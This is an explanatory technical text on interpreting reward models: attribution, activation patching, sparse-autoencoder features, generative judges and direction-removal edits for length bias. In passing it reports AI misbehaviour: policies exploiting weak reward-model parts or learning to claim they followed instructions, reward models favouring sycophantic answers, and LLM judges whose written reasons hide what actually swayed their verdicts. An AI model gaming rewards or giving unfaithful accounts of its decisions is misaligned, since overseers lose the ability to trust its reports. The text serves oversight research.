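For a preference pair, the useful quantity is the difference between the two provisional scores. Suppose a four-layer reward model prefers a draft with an apology to one without, and the difference after each layer is 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 2.0. The difference first reaches half its final value, 1.0, at layer 4. Nadaf records this layer as a fraction of the network's depth and treats it as the point where the preference forms.

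That description is a little too strong, because the provisional scores show a preference only when it appears along w_r. A much earlier layer may already have distinguished the two drafts and stored the result in another direction, which a later layer then converts into points.

### Activation patching

Attribution describes what each part added to the score in a normal run. It doesn't show what would happen if that part had done something else. Activation patching tests this directly, in three steps:

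1. Run the reward model on the rejected answer and store what each part adds.
2. Run it on the preferred answer, but replace one part's output with the stored output from the rejected answer.
3. Let the later layers run as usual and measure how far the score falls.

If the score falls a long way, the preferred answer's high score depended on that part. The person can also patch in the other direction, putting the part's output from the preferred answer into the run on the rejected answer, to see whether that part alone is enough to raise the score. If there is no second answer, the person can replace the output with zeros or an average. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that different replacements can lead to different conclusions about the same model and task.

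Patching takes much longer than attribution because a full sweep needs a new run for every part. Using an 8-billion-parameter reward model and one high-end graphics processor, Nadaf reports that attribution on one pair took about 10 seconds and patching all 64 parts took about 30 minutes. At those speeds, 695 pairs would take about two hours with attribution and more than two weeks with patching.

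### A network where the two methods disagree

Attribution and patching can give opposite answers in a network with only three parts. Here w_r has length 1, b is zero, and we ignore the rescaling.

- The early part adds a number a = 1 at a right angle to w_r. It might represent the fact that a bank's draft reply contains an apology.
- The late part adds 3a along w_r, turning the apology into three points.
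- The backup comes last and adds 3a minus whatever the late part added, also along w_r.

In a normal run the late part adds 3, the backup adds 0, and the score is 3.

| Part | Contribution to the score | Fall in the score if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 3 |
| Late | 3 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 |

Removing the early part sets a to zero, so the other two parts add nothing and the score falls to 0. Removing the late part leaves the score unchanged, because the backup then adds the missing 3.

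Both columns are correct. The first shows where the points entered the sum, and the second shows what the score depended on. Someone who saw only the first column might delete the late part to stop the reward model from favouring apologies, but apologies would still earn three points. The second column can also mislead, because it suggests that the late part and the backup are both irrelevant, when removing them together lowers the score to 0.

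The layer-by-layer reading would place the preference at the late part, although the early part had already determined it.

### Tests on Skywork and ArmoRM

Nadaf applied these methods to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, two published reward models with 32 layers each. The preference pairs came from RewardBench, a public test set for reward models. There were about 695 pairs per model, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

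In Skywork, the difference between the two answers reached half its final size at an average depth of about 0.90, or around the 29th layer. The averages for the four qualities ranged from 0.90 to 0.93. In ArmoRM, the averages ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair.

Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's variation to its design. The model computes 19 scores, and a small network mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt, so ArmoRM has no single reward direction. Nadaf used the average of the 19 directions instead, which makes the readings harder to interpret because that average isn't the direction that determines the score for any particular prompt. The final differences also averaged only 0.02 to 0.10 points, so random variation in the early layers could more easily reach half the final difference.

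In both networks, attribution traced most of the score to the last few MLPs. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. In Skywork, the top ten were nearly the same for every quality tested, including verbosity, so knowing which components contributed most does little to explain why an answer earned its score.

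Nadaf then compared attribution with patching, using one pair for each of three qualities. For each pair, Nadaf ranked the 64 parts by the size of their contribution and again by the size of their patching effect. The Spearman rank correlation between two rankings is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For the three-part network above, it is −0.5.

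| Quality (one pair each) | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the three largest contributions came from the last three MLPs, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. The three largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs and the first attention part, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09 points. On the correctness pair, attention parts in the middle of the network had the largest effects.

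These results come from a single-author preprint, and nobody appears to have replicated them as of October 2026. The preprint also miscounts its correlations. It says that three of the six are negative and two are statistically significant, but its table shows four negative ones, of which three are significant at the usual 5% level. Each significance test covers the 64 parts on one pair, so it gives no assurance about other pairs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) shows how a result can fail to carry over in GPT-2, an older text generator. Researchers identified the parts that pushed the output in the intended direction on one example, but patching the same parts on another example pushed it the opposite way.

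### Why the last MLP should have had an effect

According to Nadaf, patching the late MLPs had almost no effect because the network is redundant, with other paths making up for a missing late MLP but not for a missing early layer. This happens in the three-part network, where the backup comes after the late part, but it can't explain the result for the last MLP, because there is no later layer to respond when its output changes. Replacing that output for the last token must change w_r·h by exactly the change in the MLP's contribution, so exchanging the two answers' last-token outputs on the helpfulness pair should have moved w_r·h by 5.60. Only the final rescaling could alter the effect of that change on the score.

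A more likely explanation is the way the software lines up the two answers. Attribution uses only the last token, but patching replaces a part's output at many positions. The software copies activations from one text to the other position by position, from the first token to the end of the shorter text. If the preferred answer is longer, its last token keeps its original activation, and patching the last MLP has no effect because that MLP can affect the score only through the last token. If the preferred answer is shorter, its last token receives an activation from the middle of the rejected answer. The preprint doesn't give the lengths of the answers, so it is unclear which of these happened.

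The large effects in the early layers are also suspicious. Replacing all the activations in the preferred run with the rejected answer's would lower the score by the gap between the two answers' scores, which averaged 6.4 points for helpfulness pairs in Skywork. Replacing the first MLP's output alone changed the score by 30.31. Unless this pair had an unusually large gap, the patch probably put the network into a state that neither answer would produce. Nadaf's library can flag such states by comparing patched activations with ordinary ones, but the preprint reports these results without that check.

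The three-part network is enough to establish the distinction between attribution and patching without this experiment. But −0.256 is not a reliable estimate of how badly attribution predicts patching in Skywork. A better test would use many pairs with answers of equal length and patch only the last token, so that both methods measured the same outputs.

### Estimating patching effects with gradients

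The person can approximate patching with less computation. For each part, they multiply the difference between its outputs on the two answers by the gradient of the score, as in saliency maps, but with respect to the part's output. One backward pass gives the gradients for every part. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using this method to find promising parts and then checking them with exact patching.

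Researchers call this attribution patching, but it differs from splitting the score along w_r because the gradient includes a part's effects through later parts. In the three-part network, a small increase in a raises the score by three times as much, so the early part gets 3. Raising the late part's output makes the backup fall by the same amount, so the late part gets 0. Removal gave the same numbers. The estimate is exact here because the toy network contains only sums and multiples. Real networks contain other operations, so the estimate may not be exact for them.

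*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of estimate on five open language models acting as judges. These judges write a rating from 1 to 5 and have no reward direction, so the paper instead used the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gives each rating. The paired prompts had the same number of tokens, which avoids the alignment problem in Nadaf's comparison.

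The team ranked the connections between parts by their gradient estimates. It then ran the model on the altered prompt and restored the top-ranked connections to their original values. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating. Restoring random connections recovered almost nothing. One of the failures was a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on RewardBench, the task closest to a reward model's job, where restoring the top-ranked connections recovered almost none of the difference. In the 27-billion-parameter version, restoring five connections recovered nearly all of it.

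Attribution can predict causal effects when it accounts for later layers. Nobody has shown that this holds for Skywork or ArmoRM, but a person with limited computing time has good reason to use gradients to choose which parts to patch. The direct split would assign zero to the early part of the toy network, so a person relying on it would skip that part.

### Other studies of the parts inside reward models

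In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) traced the effects of neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. They trained 54 small reward models, some on preferences about helpfulness, some on preferences about harmlessness and some on both. In each model, they set to zero the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data. This lowered the harmlessness models' accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 percentage points, and the helpfulness models' accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points. Removing random neurons did less damage.

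Tanwar and Atanasova also found that removing one aim's neurons often improved accuracy on the other aim, and concluded that these neurons suppress the other aim. On the AlpacaEval and LLMBar tests, where the model chooses between two answers, every change moved accuracy towards 50%, raising scores below it and lowering scores above it. General damage to the network would have the same effect, and is a simpler possible explanation. Removing equally active neurons unrelated to either aim would help to separate the two explanations.

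Their patching result is harder to dismiss. Nearly half of the neurons they selected for one aim were also selected for the other. When they copied the activations of these shared neurons into a model trained on both aims, activations from the helpfulness model and the harmlessness model pushed it in opposite directions. Damage alone would not explain why the direction depends on the source. Someone inspecting a reward model may therefore be unable to assign a neuron just one role.

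Early layers also matter in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* by Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), who looked for neurons whose activations rose or fell with an answer's length or formatting. In two published reward models, most of these neurons were in the early layers. This fits the idea that early layers detect a property and late layers convert it into points. But a neuron can track length without affecting the score. When the researchers fixed the selected neurons at their median values, accuracy on pairs where the better answer was shorter rose by only about a tenth of a percentage point in each model.

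*Alignment is Localized* (2025) instead found the effect of patching concentrated in the middle of the network, at layer 8 of a 16-layer text generator trained on human preferences. It used a small set of examples. This result doesn't contradict Skywork's depth of 0.90, because patching can detect a preference before it appears along w_r. The models are also too different for a direct comparison.

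All of these studies used fairly ordinary examples. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) proposes that reward models contain specialised groups of parts for rare situations, and that these parts are easier for a policy to exploit because they receive little training. The paper gives no measurements to support this hypothesis. If it is right, tracing scores on common prompts would not reveal the parts that most need inspection.

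### The "agreement" direction in Skywork

A person can also start from a concept and check whether it lies along the reward direction w_r, as Nadaf did for six concepts. For agreement, Nadaf took pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that shows agreement and one that doesn't, and subtracted their last-token activations. The average of these differences, scaled to length 1, is the concept's direction v. The cosine between v and w_r is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

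Nadaf then added multiples of v to the activation and measured the score. In Skywork, each unit added along the agreement direction raised the score by 1.002 points, and the relationship was linear. The preprint calls this a causal slope.

| Concept in Skywork | Cosine with w_r | Slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
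| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The last column, which is not in the preprint, is almost constant, and there is a simple reason why it might be. The library adds v after the final layer unless the user chooses another. At that point only the rescaling and the dot product remain. Ignoring the rescaling, the change in the score is

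w_r·(h + αv) − w_r·h = α(w_r·v) = α × (length of w_r) × (cosine)

The slope is then the cosine multiplied by a constant, and the graph is straight whatever the concept is. Any direction with the same cosine would give the same line, even one chosen at random. If Nadaf used the default layer, as the constant ratio suggests, the slopes contain no information about how Skywork processes agreement. Adding the direction at layer 10 would test that processing, because the remaining layers could amplify the direction, cancel it or ignore it.

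The names of the directions also need checking, because confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet both directions raise Skywork's score. The six directions may share something that has little to do with their names, such as a difference in writing quality between the two sets of examples.

A separate test seems to contradict the agreement result. Nadaf gave Skywork pairs of answers to a false claim, one flattering the user by agreeing and one correcting them, and Skywork scored the flattering answers lower. The effect size was −5.82, but from only two pairs. This measure divides the average difference by their spread, so with two pairs it is large whenever the differences happen to be similar. Penalties of 2.0 and 2.5 points give the same effect size as penalties of 0.20 and 0.25.

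Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards correct agreement and penalises agreement that is only flattering. This is possible, but two pairs and an unverified direction aren't enough to establish it. Nadaf also proposes subtracting the agreement direction from w_r and retraining, but hasn't tried this. Until someone knows whether the direction represents flattery, the edit could just as easily remove a preference for correct answers.

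A larger study gives reason to doubt that reward models generally penalise flattery. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that please the user, persists. Sycophancy also resisted a simple correction based on linear directions, while length bias did not. A single agreement direction may therefore capture only part of what makes a flattering answer score well.

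## Breaking a score into named concepts

Nadaf chose six concepts in advance and then looked for their directions in Skywork. That method finds only what the person thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that first finds thousands of recurring directions in a model's activations, which someone then names. If the names are right, a person can read a score as a list of concepts, each with its own number of points.

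### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation h and rewrites it as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + b

Each d_i is a direction, also called a feature, and is a fixed list of numbers as long as h. Each f_i is a number, zero or positive, that measures how strongly the feature is present in this text. The list b is the same for every text. The set of all directions is called the dictionary, and it usually has several times as many directions as h has numbers. For any one text, nearly all the f_i are zero.

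The network has two halves. The encoder computes the strengths by multiplying h by a matrix of weights, adding a constant and setting negative results to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds everything up. Training on many activations reduces

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + … + f_M)

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The squared distance penalises inaccuracy, the sum penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance. The TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths. No human labels enter at this stage. Researchers hope that directions which describe many texts in few terms will match things a person recognises, such as an apology or a line of code.

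If h is the final activation, the score is w_r·h plus a constant, called b_r here to keep it apart from the list b. Substituting the sum for h gives

r ≈ f₁(w_r·d₁) + … + f_M(w_r·d_M) + w_r·b + b_r

Each unit of feature i adds w_r·d_i points to the score. The last two terms are the same for every text, so they cancel in the difference between two answers' scores.

Like attribution by layer, this breakdown by feature shows what added points to the score, which may not be what the score depended on. It also works only on the activation that w_r multiplies. A feature from a middle layer passes through more layers before that point, so w_r·d_i doesn't give its effect on the score.

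### A score with three features

Suppose each activation in the bank's reward model consists of only two numbers, with w_r = (2, −1) and both constants zero. The dictionary has three directions: d₁ = (1, 0) for answering the question, d₂ = (0, 1) for blaming the customer, and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) for apologising. For one draft, h = (2.3, 1.4), and the encoder returns strengths of 1, 0 and 2.

| Feature | Strength | Points per unit | Points |
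|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Blames the customer | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Apologises | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 2.8 |

The actual score is 2 × 2.3 − 1.4 = 3.2, so 0.4 points are missing. The features rebuild h as (2.2, 1.6), which leaves a reconstruction error of (0.1, −0.2), and w_r turns that error into 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 points. The error's squared length is less than 1% of that of h, but its effect is an eighth of the score and half as large as the points for apologising. Training penalises errors equally in every direction, while the score depends on only one, so an autoencoder can rebuild activations very well and still miss a significant part of the score.

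The split isn't unique either. Strengths of 2.2, 1.6 and 0 also rebuild (2.2, 1.6) and give the same total, 4.4 − 1.6 = 2.8. Under this split, the draft contains no apology and loses 1.6 points for blaming the customer. The sparsity penalty favours the original split because its strengths add up to 3 instead of 3.8. So the explanation depends partly on a penalty that researchers added to keep the list of concepts short.

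### Features in a finished model

In 2023, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of small open language models. They looked inside text generators after reinforcement learning, rather than a separate reward model, for signs of what the generators had learned about the reward. An autoencoder can learn a different dictionary of features with each training run, so the team trained two of different sizes, favoured the features that appeared in both, and used GPT-4 to name features.

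One of these generators, with 70 million parameters, had learned to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. Of the 50 features the team sampled from it, 21 had names that mentioned opinions or reviews of movies. But so did 13 of 50 in the model before this training, which is implausibly many for a general text generator. The team concluded that its sample texts, all movie reviews, had skewed the names. If a feature responds to any negative opinion and the labeller is given only movie reviews, "negative movie review" fits every example. The team said the data gave no clear picture of the reward model.

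Later work looked inside reward models themselves. *SAFER* (2025) encoded a trained reward model's activations on chosen and rejected answers from a safety dataset, and kept the features rated 5, the highest relevance rating, as safety-related. It then used these features to alter and clean preference data.

The advantage of reading a finished model is that the person inspects the same network that trains the policy. The disadvantages are reconstruction error and the need to guess names for the concepts afterward. Several teams have instead built reward models whose scores consist of readable parts from the start.

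### ArmoRM: 19 ratings and a mixing network

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced ArmoRM, one of the two models Nadaf inspected, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They froze an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters and replaced its reward direction with 19 directions, one for each quality rated in eight public datasets. The qualities include helpfulness, honesty, safety and code readability. They trained each direction w_i to predict its quality's rating, r_i = w_i·h, on a scale from 0 to 1.

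Most of these predicted ratings rose with verbosity. To correct this, the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one:

r_i' = r_i − λ_i r_verbosity

Each λ_i was chosen so that the corrected rating had no rank correlation with verbosity across one large dataset. This removes the correlation on average, but the rating could still correlate with verbosity for particular kinds of prompt.

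A small gating network then takes the prompt, without the answer, and returns 19 non-negative weights g_i(x) that add up to 1. The score is the weighted sum of the corrected ratings. The gating is meant to make safety count heavily for prompts that could elicit a dangerous answer and very little for requests for help with algebra.

All 19 ratings are dot products with the same activation, so for any given prompt they collapse into a single reward direction:

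w_r(x) = Σ g_i(x)(w_i − λ_i w_verbosity)

Nadaf's plain average leaves out the gate and the length correction. Someone who computed w_r(x) for each prompt could trace ArmoRM's score as directly as Skywork's.

ArmoRM's extra structure didn't hurt its accuracy on the first version of RewardBench. ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the frozen model it is built on and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

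The names of the 19 parts come from the datasets. About 200 people in the United States rated the answers in one dataset, and GPT-4 rated those in another. ArmoRM's "honesty" is therefore a prediction of what GPT-4 marked as honest under a particular rubric. ArmoRM's designers kept two separate helpfulness ratings because different judges had applied different rubrics. They report how well the combined score predicts preferences, but not how well each part predicts its own rating on new answers. ArmoRM also needed a length correction, since a helpfulness rating that rises with verbosity partly measures verbosity, despite its name. A person can see that helpfulness added 0.3 points, but not what in the answer raised the score.

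### SARM: a score computed from sparse features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, a paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, put the autoencoder inside the reward model. They built the model, called SARM, in three steps:

1. They trained a TopK autoencoder on activations from halfway up a Llama 3 text generator, using only the last token of each sentence in ordinary web text.
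2. They removed all the layers above that point and attached the encoder in their place. The score doesn't need the decoder.
3. They gave each feature a weight w_i, so that the score is f₁w₁ + … + f_M w_M. They then trained these weights and the remaining lower layers on preference pairs, and kept the encoder fixed.

In the version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the dictionary has 65,536 features, and at most 192 of them are above zero for any text. The model computes the score from these features, so the list of points adds up exactly to the score, with nothing left out like the missing 0.4 in the toy example.

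However, the third step can change what the features mean. The encoder learned its directions from the original activations, and preference training then changes the layers that feed it. A feature that once responded to medical advice could come to respond to something else that helps predict preferences. Zhang and colleagues wait until after this training to name the features, which helps, but the training does nothing to keep them nameable.

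On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, they report these overall scores:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 4.3 | 73.6 |
| SARM-4B with a random layer in place of the trained encoder | 4.3 | 68.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 7.5 | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM | 7.5 | 66.5 |
| SARM-3B | 2.7 | 64.2 |

In this comparison, making the score readable did not reduce accuracy, though the figures include no measure of spread. The five-point gain over the random layer suggests that the autoencoder's features help predict preferences, but it doesn't measure whether the features are named correctly.

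GPT-4o named each feature by reading the texts that activated it and explaining what they had in common. It also graded the consistency of the pattern from 1 to 5. The researchers also tested the feature most closely linked to preferred answers on a set of safety prompts. They multiplied its weight by a constant and checked the scores on a different benchmark. Scores for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose, and other scores hardly moved. So the feature singles out such answers beyond the data used to find it. But many names would fit this result, including "refuses politely" and "suggests an alternative".

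### SparseRM: a cheap model with a less readable score

Liu, Li and colleagues designed *SparseRM* (AAAI 2026) mainly to reduce the resources needed to train a reward model. They left the language model unchanged and used autoencoders that others had published. They counted how often each feature was active on preferred and on rejected answers, then kept the 128 features most skewed towards preferred answers and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. For each answer, SparseRM computes the dot product of the language model's activation with each of these 256 features' directions, and a small network turns the results into a score. Only that network needs training, so SparseRM trains under 1% as many parameters as conventional reward models do.

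Liu and colleagues give no RewardBench 2 score. They tested accuracy on preference pairs from three datasets, with several different inputs to the small network:

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 chosen directions (SparseRM) | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Feature strengths f_i | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
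| Whole activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions come within three points of the chosen ones, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on finding meaningful features. But policies scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher when the team filtered their training data with SparseRM instead of the whole activation.

SparseRM is also harder to interpret than its name suggests, because it uses dot products with feature directions instead of the features' strengths. The two differ because directions overlap. In the toy example, the strength of "blames the customer" is 0, but its dot product with h is 1.4. A name based on the texts where a feature is active may therefore not apply to the dot product. The small network then mixes all 256 values, so the score is no longer a simple sum with one term per feature. The version that used the strengths themselves would have been easier to interpret, but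 it was 1.8 to 2.2 points less accurate.

The team looked up labels for its top ten TruthfulQA features on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue where language models write most of the labels. The team says four of the ten features directly concern whether a statement is correct. The labels for those four are about untrue remarks, negation or disagreement, joking, and concluding statements. Only the label about untrue remarks clearly supports the claim.

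### When a name fits only the best examples

A dictionary of 65,536 features is far too long for one person to name by hand, so language models usually do it. The names can be inaccurate, as some of SARM's published examples show. GPT-4o named feature 60427 "Ethical considerations" and found no clear deviations from that theme. Two of the three sample texts fit: a warning about requests for sensitive information, and a suggestion to discuss equality and respect. The third is a closing line that invites the user to "feel free to ask" further questions. The feature has a positive weight, so a bank's draft could earn points under "ethical considerations" for ending with a stock phrase.

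Feature 13950, "Derogatory and offensive", is active on a mild joke about tourists in a bar and on advice to use aliases. The same sentence about reusable code appears among the examples for both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". A person who reads only the names would probably approve of all these weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some features have unclear meanings and that their method can't guarantee that features match human concepts.

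Labellers usually see the texts where a feature is strongest, but weaker activations can matter more in total. Suppose a feature has a strength of 5 on each of ten texts about ethics and 0.5 on each of a thousand texts with polite endings. The label "ethics" would fit all ten of the top examples, but politeness would account for ten times as much of the feature's effect on scores, since the strengths add up to 500 for the polite texts and 50 for the ethics texts.

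A better check is to test the name on texts the labeller hasn't seen. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the standard version, in which a language model writes a description from some examples and then predicts which new texts will activate the feature. GPT-4o's grade for SARM is weaker evidence because it is based on the same texts as the name.

A name that predicts well can still be wrong about the cause, because different properties often occur together. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions written by language models. A subset of its features separated the two groups cleanly, but calling them "good reasoning" features could be wrong, because the groups also differed in format and length. A boxed final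 answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones, and the median lengths were 1,211 and 453 words.

The team therefore ran controls. They measured separation by the probability that a randomly chosen high-reward solution ranks above a randomly chosen low-reward one, where 0.5 is guessing. A simple classifier that counts words and phrases reached 0.75 on solutions it hadn't seen. Length, a completed reasoning section and a boxed answer together reached 0.70, though this varied widely between splits of the data. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't separate the groups at all. The researchers concluded that their features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete. The team had also picked the features that separated the groups and then measured the separation on the same data, which makes any result look better.

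These are single runs on a small dataset, and the network was a text generator, not a reward model. But the controls need few resources, and an overseer could run them before trusting any feature name. The researchers named two features themselves, based on the tokens that most activated each one. They called one "procedural and evaluative language" but acknowledged that it also responds to common function words, so human labellers face the same difficulty.

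### Reward models that write out their reasons

Generative reward models are language models that make a score readable in a different way, by writing out a judgement before giving a verdict. The written reasons may not have determined the verdict.

Several recent studies compare the reasons models give with those people give. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to break experts' explanations into short checklists, and inspected 93 of the checklists by hand. They asked 19 language models for reasons and verdicts on the same pairs, and had another language model match the two lists of reasons. The best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. A perfect score wasn't always possible, because a model could list at most five reasons and some checklists had up to seven.

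In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the answer that the experts preferred. o3's reasons, which included the length limit and a missing product name, matched three of the experts' four points. o3-mini matched none of them, and credited the winning answer for its emoji and for having "Under 100 Characters" in its heading. A policy trained with o3-mini as the judge could learn to claim that it had followed instructions instead of following them.

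Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found flawed critiques behind 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In mathematics, correct answers very rarely came from flawed reasoning. They point out that a bad argument seldom leads to the right number, but a judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing. Training that rewards only correct verdicts therefore also rewards many bad critiques.

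Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the checking in that study, so it partly graded itself. Of 49 critiques with known labels, it classified 45 correctly when it could compare them with the core points of a human critique, and 36 when it had to judge them alone. Without the human points, GPT-5 mini dropped from 42 correct to 24. Human reasons are evidently still useful for checking a judge.

Training can bring a judge's reasons closer to people's. Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a judge only when both its verdict and its reasons agreed with people's. The judge recovered 37% of the human reasons, compared with 25% after training on verdicts alone. *R-Align* (2026) also compares a judge's reasons with a reference explanation. *Judging the Justification* (2026) uses no references and trains the judge to prefer reasons that are valid and support its verdict. But a judge can still give sound reasons that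 people share when something else determined its verdict.

Researchers need counterfactual inputs to find out what determined a judge's choice. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to answers, such as "new (2025)" and "old (1950)", then swapped the labels while leaving the answers unchanged. The judges consistently favoured answers labelled as new over those labelled as old, and answers labelled as human over those labelled as written by a language model. Their written reasons didn't mention the labels, even though the labels affected their verdicts.

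*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses the same two measures, the share of verdicts that change and the share of explanations that mention the label, with 100 comparisons for each dataset and type of label. A nearly undecided judge may change its verdict for no particular reason, so the share of changed verdicts needs a baseline. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Kumar, 2026) adds conditions with no labels and with placebo labels, and measures whether the explanations shift with the labels.

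Researchers can inspect the internal layers of a generative judge as they would those of any other network. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) does this for 50 generative judges, nine ordinary reward models and five larger judges. The researchers recover preference information from the internal layers that is missing from the final verdict. They don't claim that the judges used this information, so it can't be taken as the true reason for a verdict.

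The written reasons are still useful as hypotheses. If a judge's stated reason for preferring a draft is its accuracy, the person can test this with a copy of the draft that has an error added. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies this idea to reward models that give only a score. A language model proposes reasons why one answer scored higher, including possible shortcuts such as length or confident wording. Each reason must name something that a small edit could add or remove. This counts as assisted oversight because the language model searches for the faults, but a person could test the proposed reasons without its help.

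## Correcting the reward model with what inspection finds

Hubinger's proposal requires the person's findings to change the reward model but doesn't specify how. In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Fein and colleagues give an explicit procedure for correcting faults that lie mostly along one direction of the final activation. The procedure doesn't require retraining the reward model.

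### Removing one direction

A correction for verbosity has three steps:

1. Build contrast pairs. For each question, take a concise correct answer and a longer version of the same answer.
2. Compute a direction p from the final activations, as Nadaf did for agreement: the average for the verbose answers minus the average for the concise ones, scaled to length 1.
3. For every new answer, replace h with h − α(p·h)p and compute the score from the result.

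The product p·h measures how far the activation extends along p, and α sets how much of that component the edit removes. With α = 1, the edit removes all of it.

Suppose activations consist of two numbers, the reward direction is w = (1, 2), and the contrast pairs give p = (1, 0).

| | Verbose answer | Concise answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Score | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 |
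| Activation after the edit | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
| Score after the edit | 2 | 3 |

The verbose answer goes from half a point ahead to a full point behind, which lowers its predicted chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model from 62% to 27%.

When the score is a dot product, changing the weights has the same effect as changing the activation:

w·(h − α(p·h)p) = (w − α(w·p)p)·h

In the example, the new weights are (0, 2), which again give scores of 2 and 3. The edit changes only these weights, not the earlier layers, so it adds no computation when the model runs. If w·p is zero, the score already doesn't depend on the direction, and the edit does nothing.

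An edit can also overshoot. With α = 1.5, the weights become (−0.5, 2) and the scores become 1 and 2.75, so each unit of verbosity now lowers the score by half a point.

The direction p contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of answers. If the longer answers are also more thorough, the edit removes some of the reward for thoroughness too.

### Length and hedging in five reward models

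Fein and colleagues tested the procedure on five published reward models. Three come from a newer Skywork series than the model Nadaf inspected, one comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa, a small text-reading network.

For the length test, a language model wrote correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and incorrect ones, averaging 184. It then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one was expanded.

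| Accuracy before → after the edit | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa performed at chance when the solutions had similar lengths, and it picked the correct one more often only when that was also the longer one, so its 83.7% is not a sign of skill. After the edit, it performed at chance again.

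The newer models had the opposite fault and penalized long answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues argue that such efforts can overcorrect. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution was verbose, because it often preferred a shorter wrong one. The edit recovered most of this loss, but the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. The team describes checking the solutions before lengthening them but not afterward, so errors introduced in that step could explain part of the penalty.

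The newer models showed the opposite preference only on this test. On RewardBench 2, all four still tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, and the edit slightly raised these correlations. Longer answers may often be better on that benchmark. A developer who looked only at RewardBench 2 would conclude that the newer models still favour length, and might add a length penalty that strengthens the models' preference for short wrong answers.

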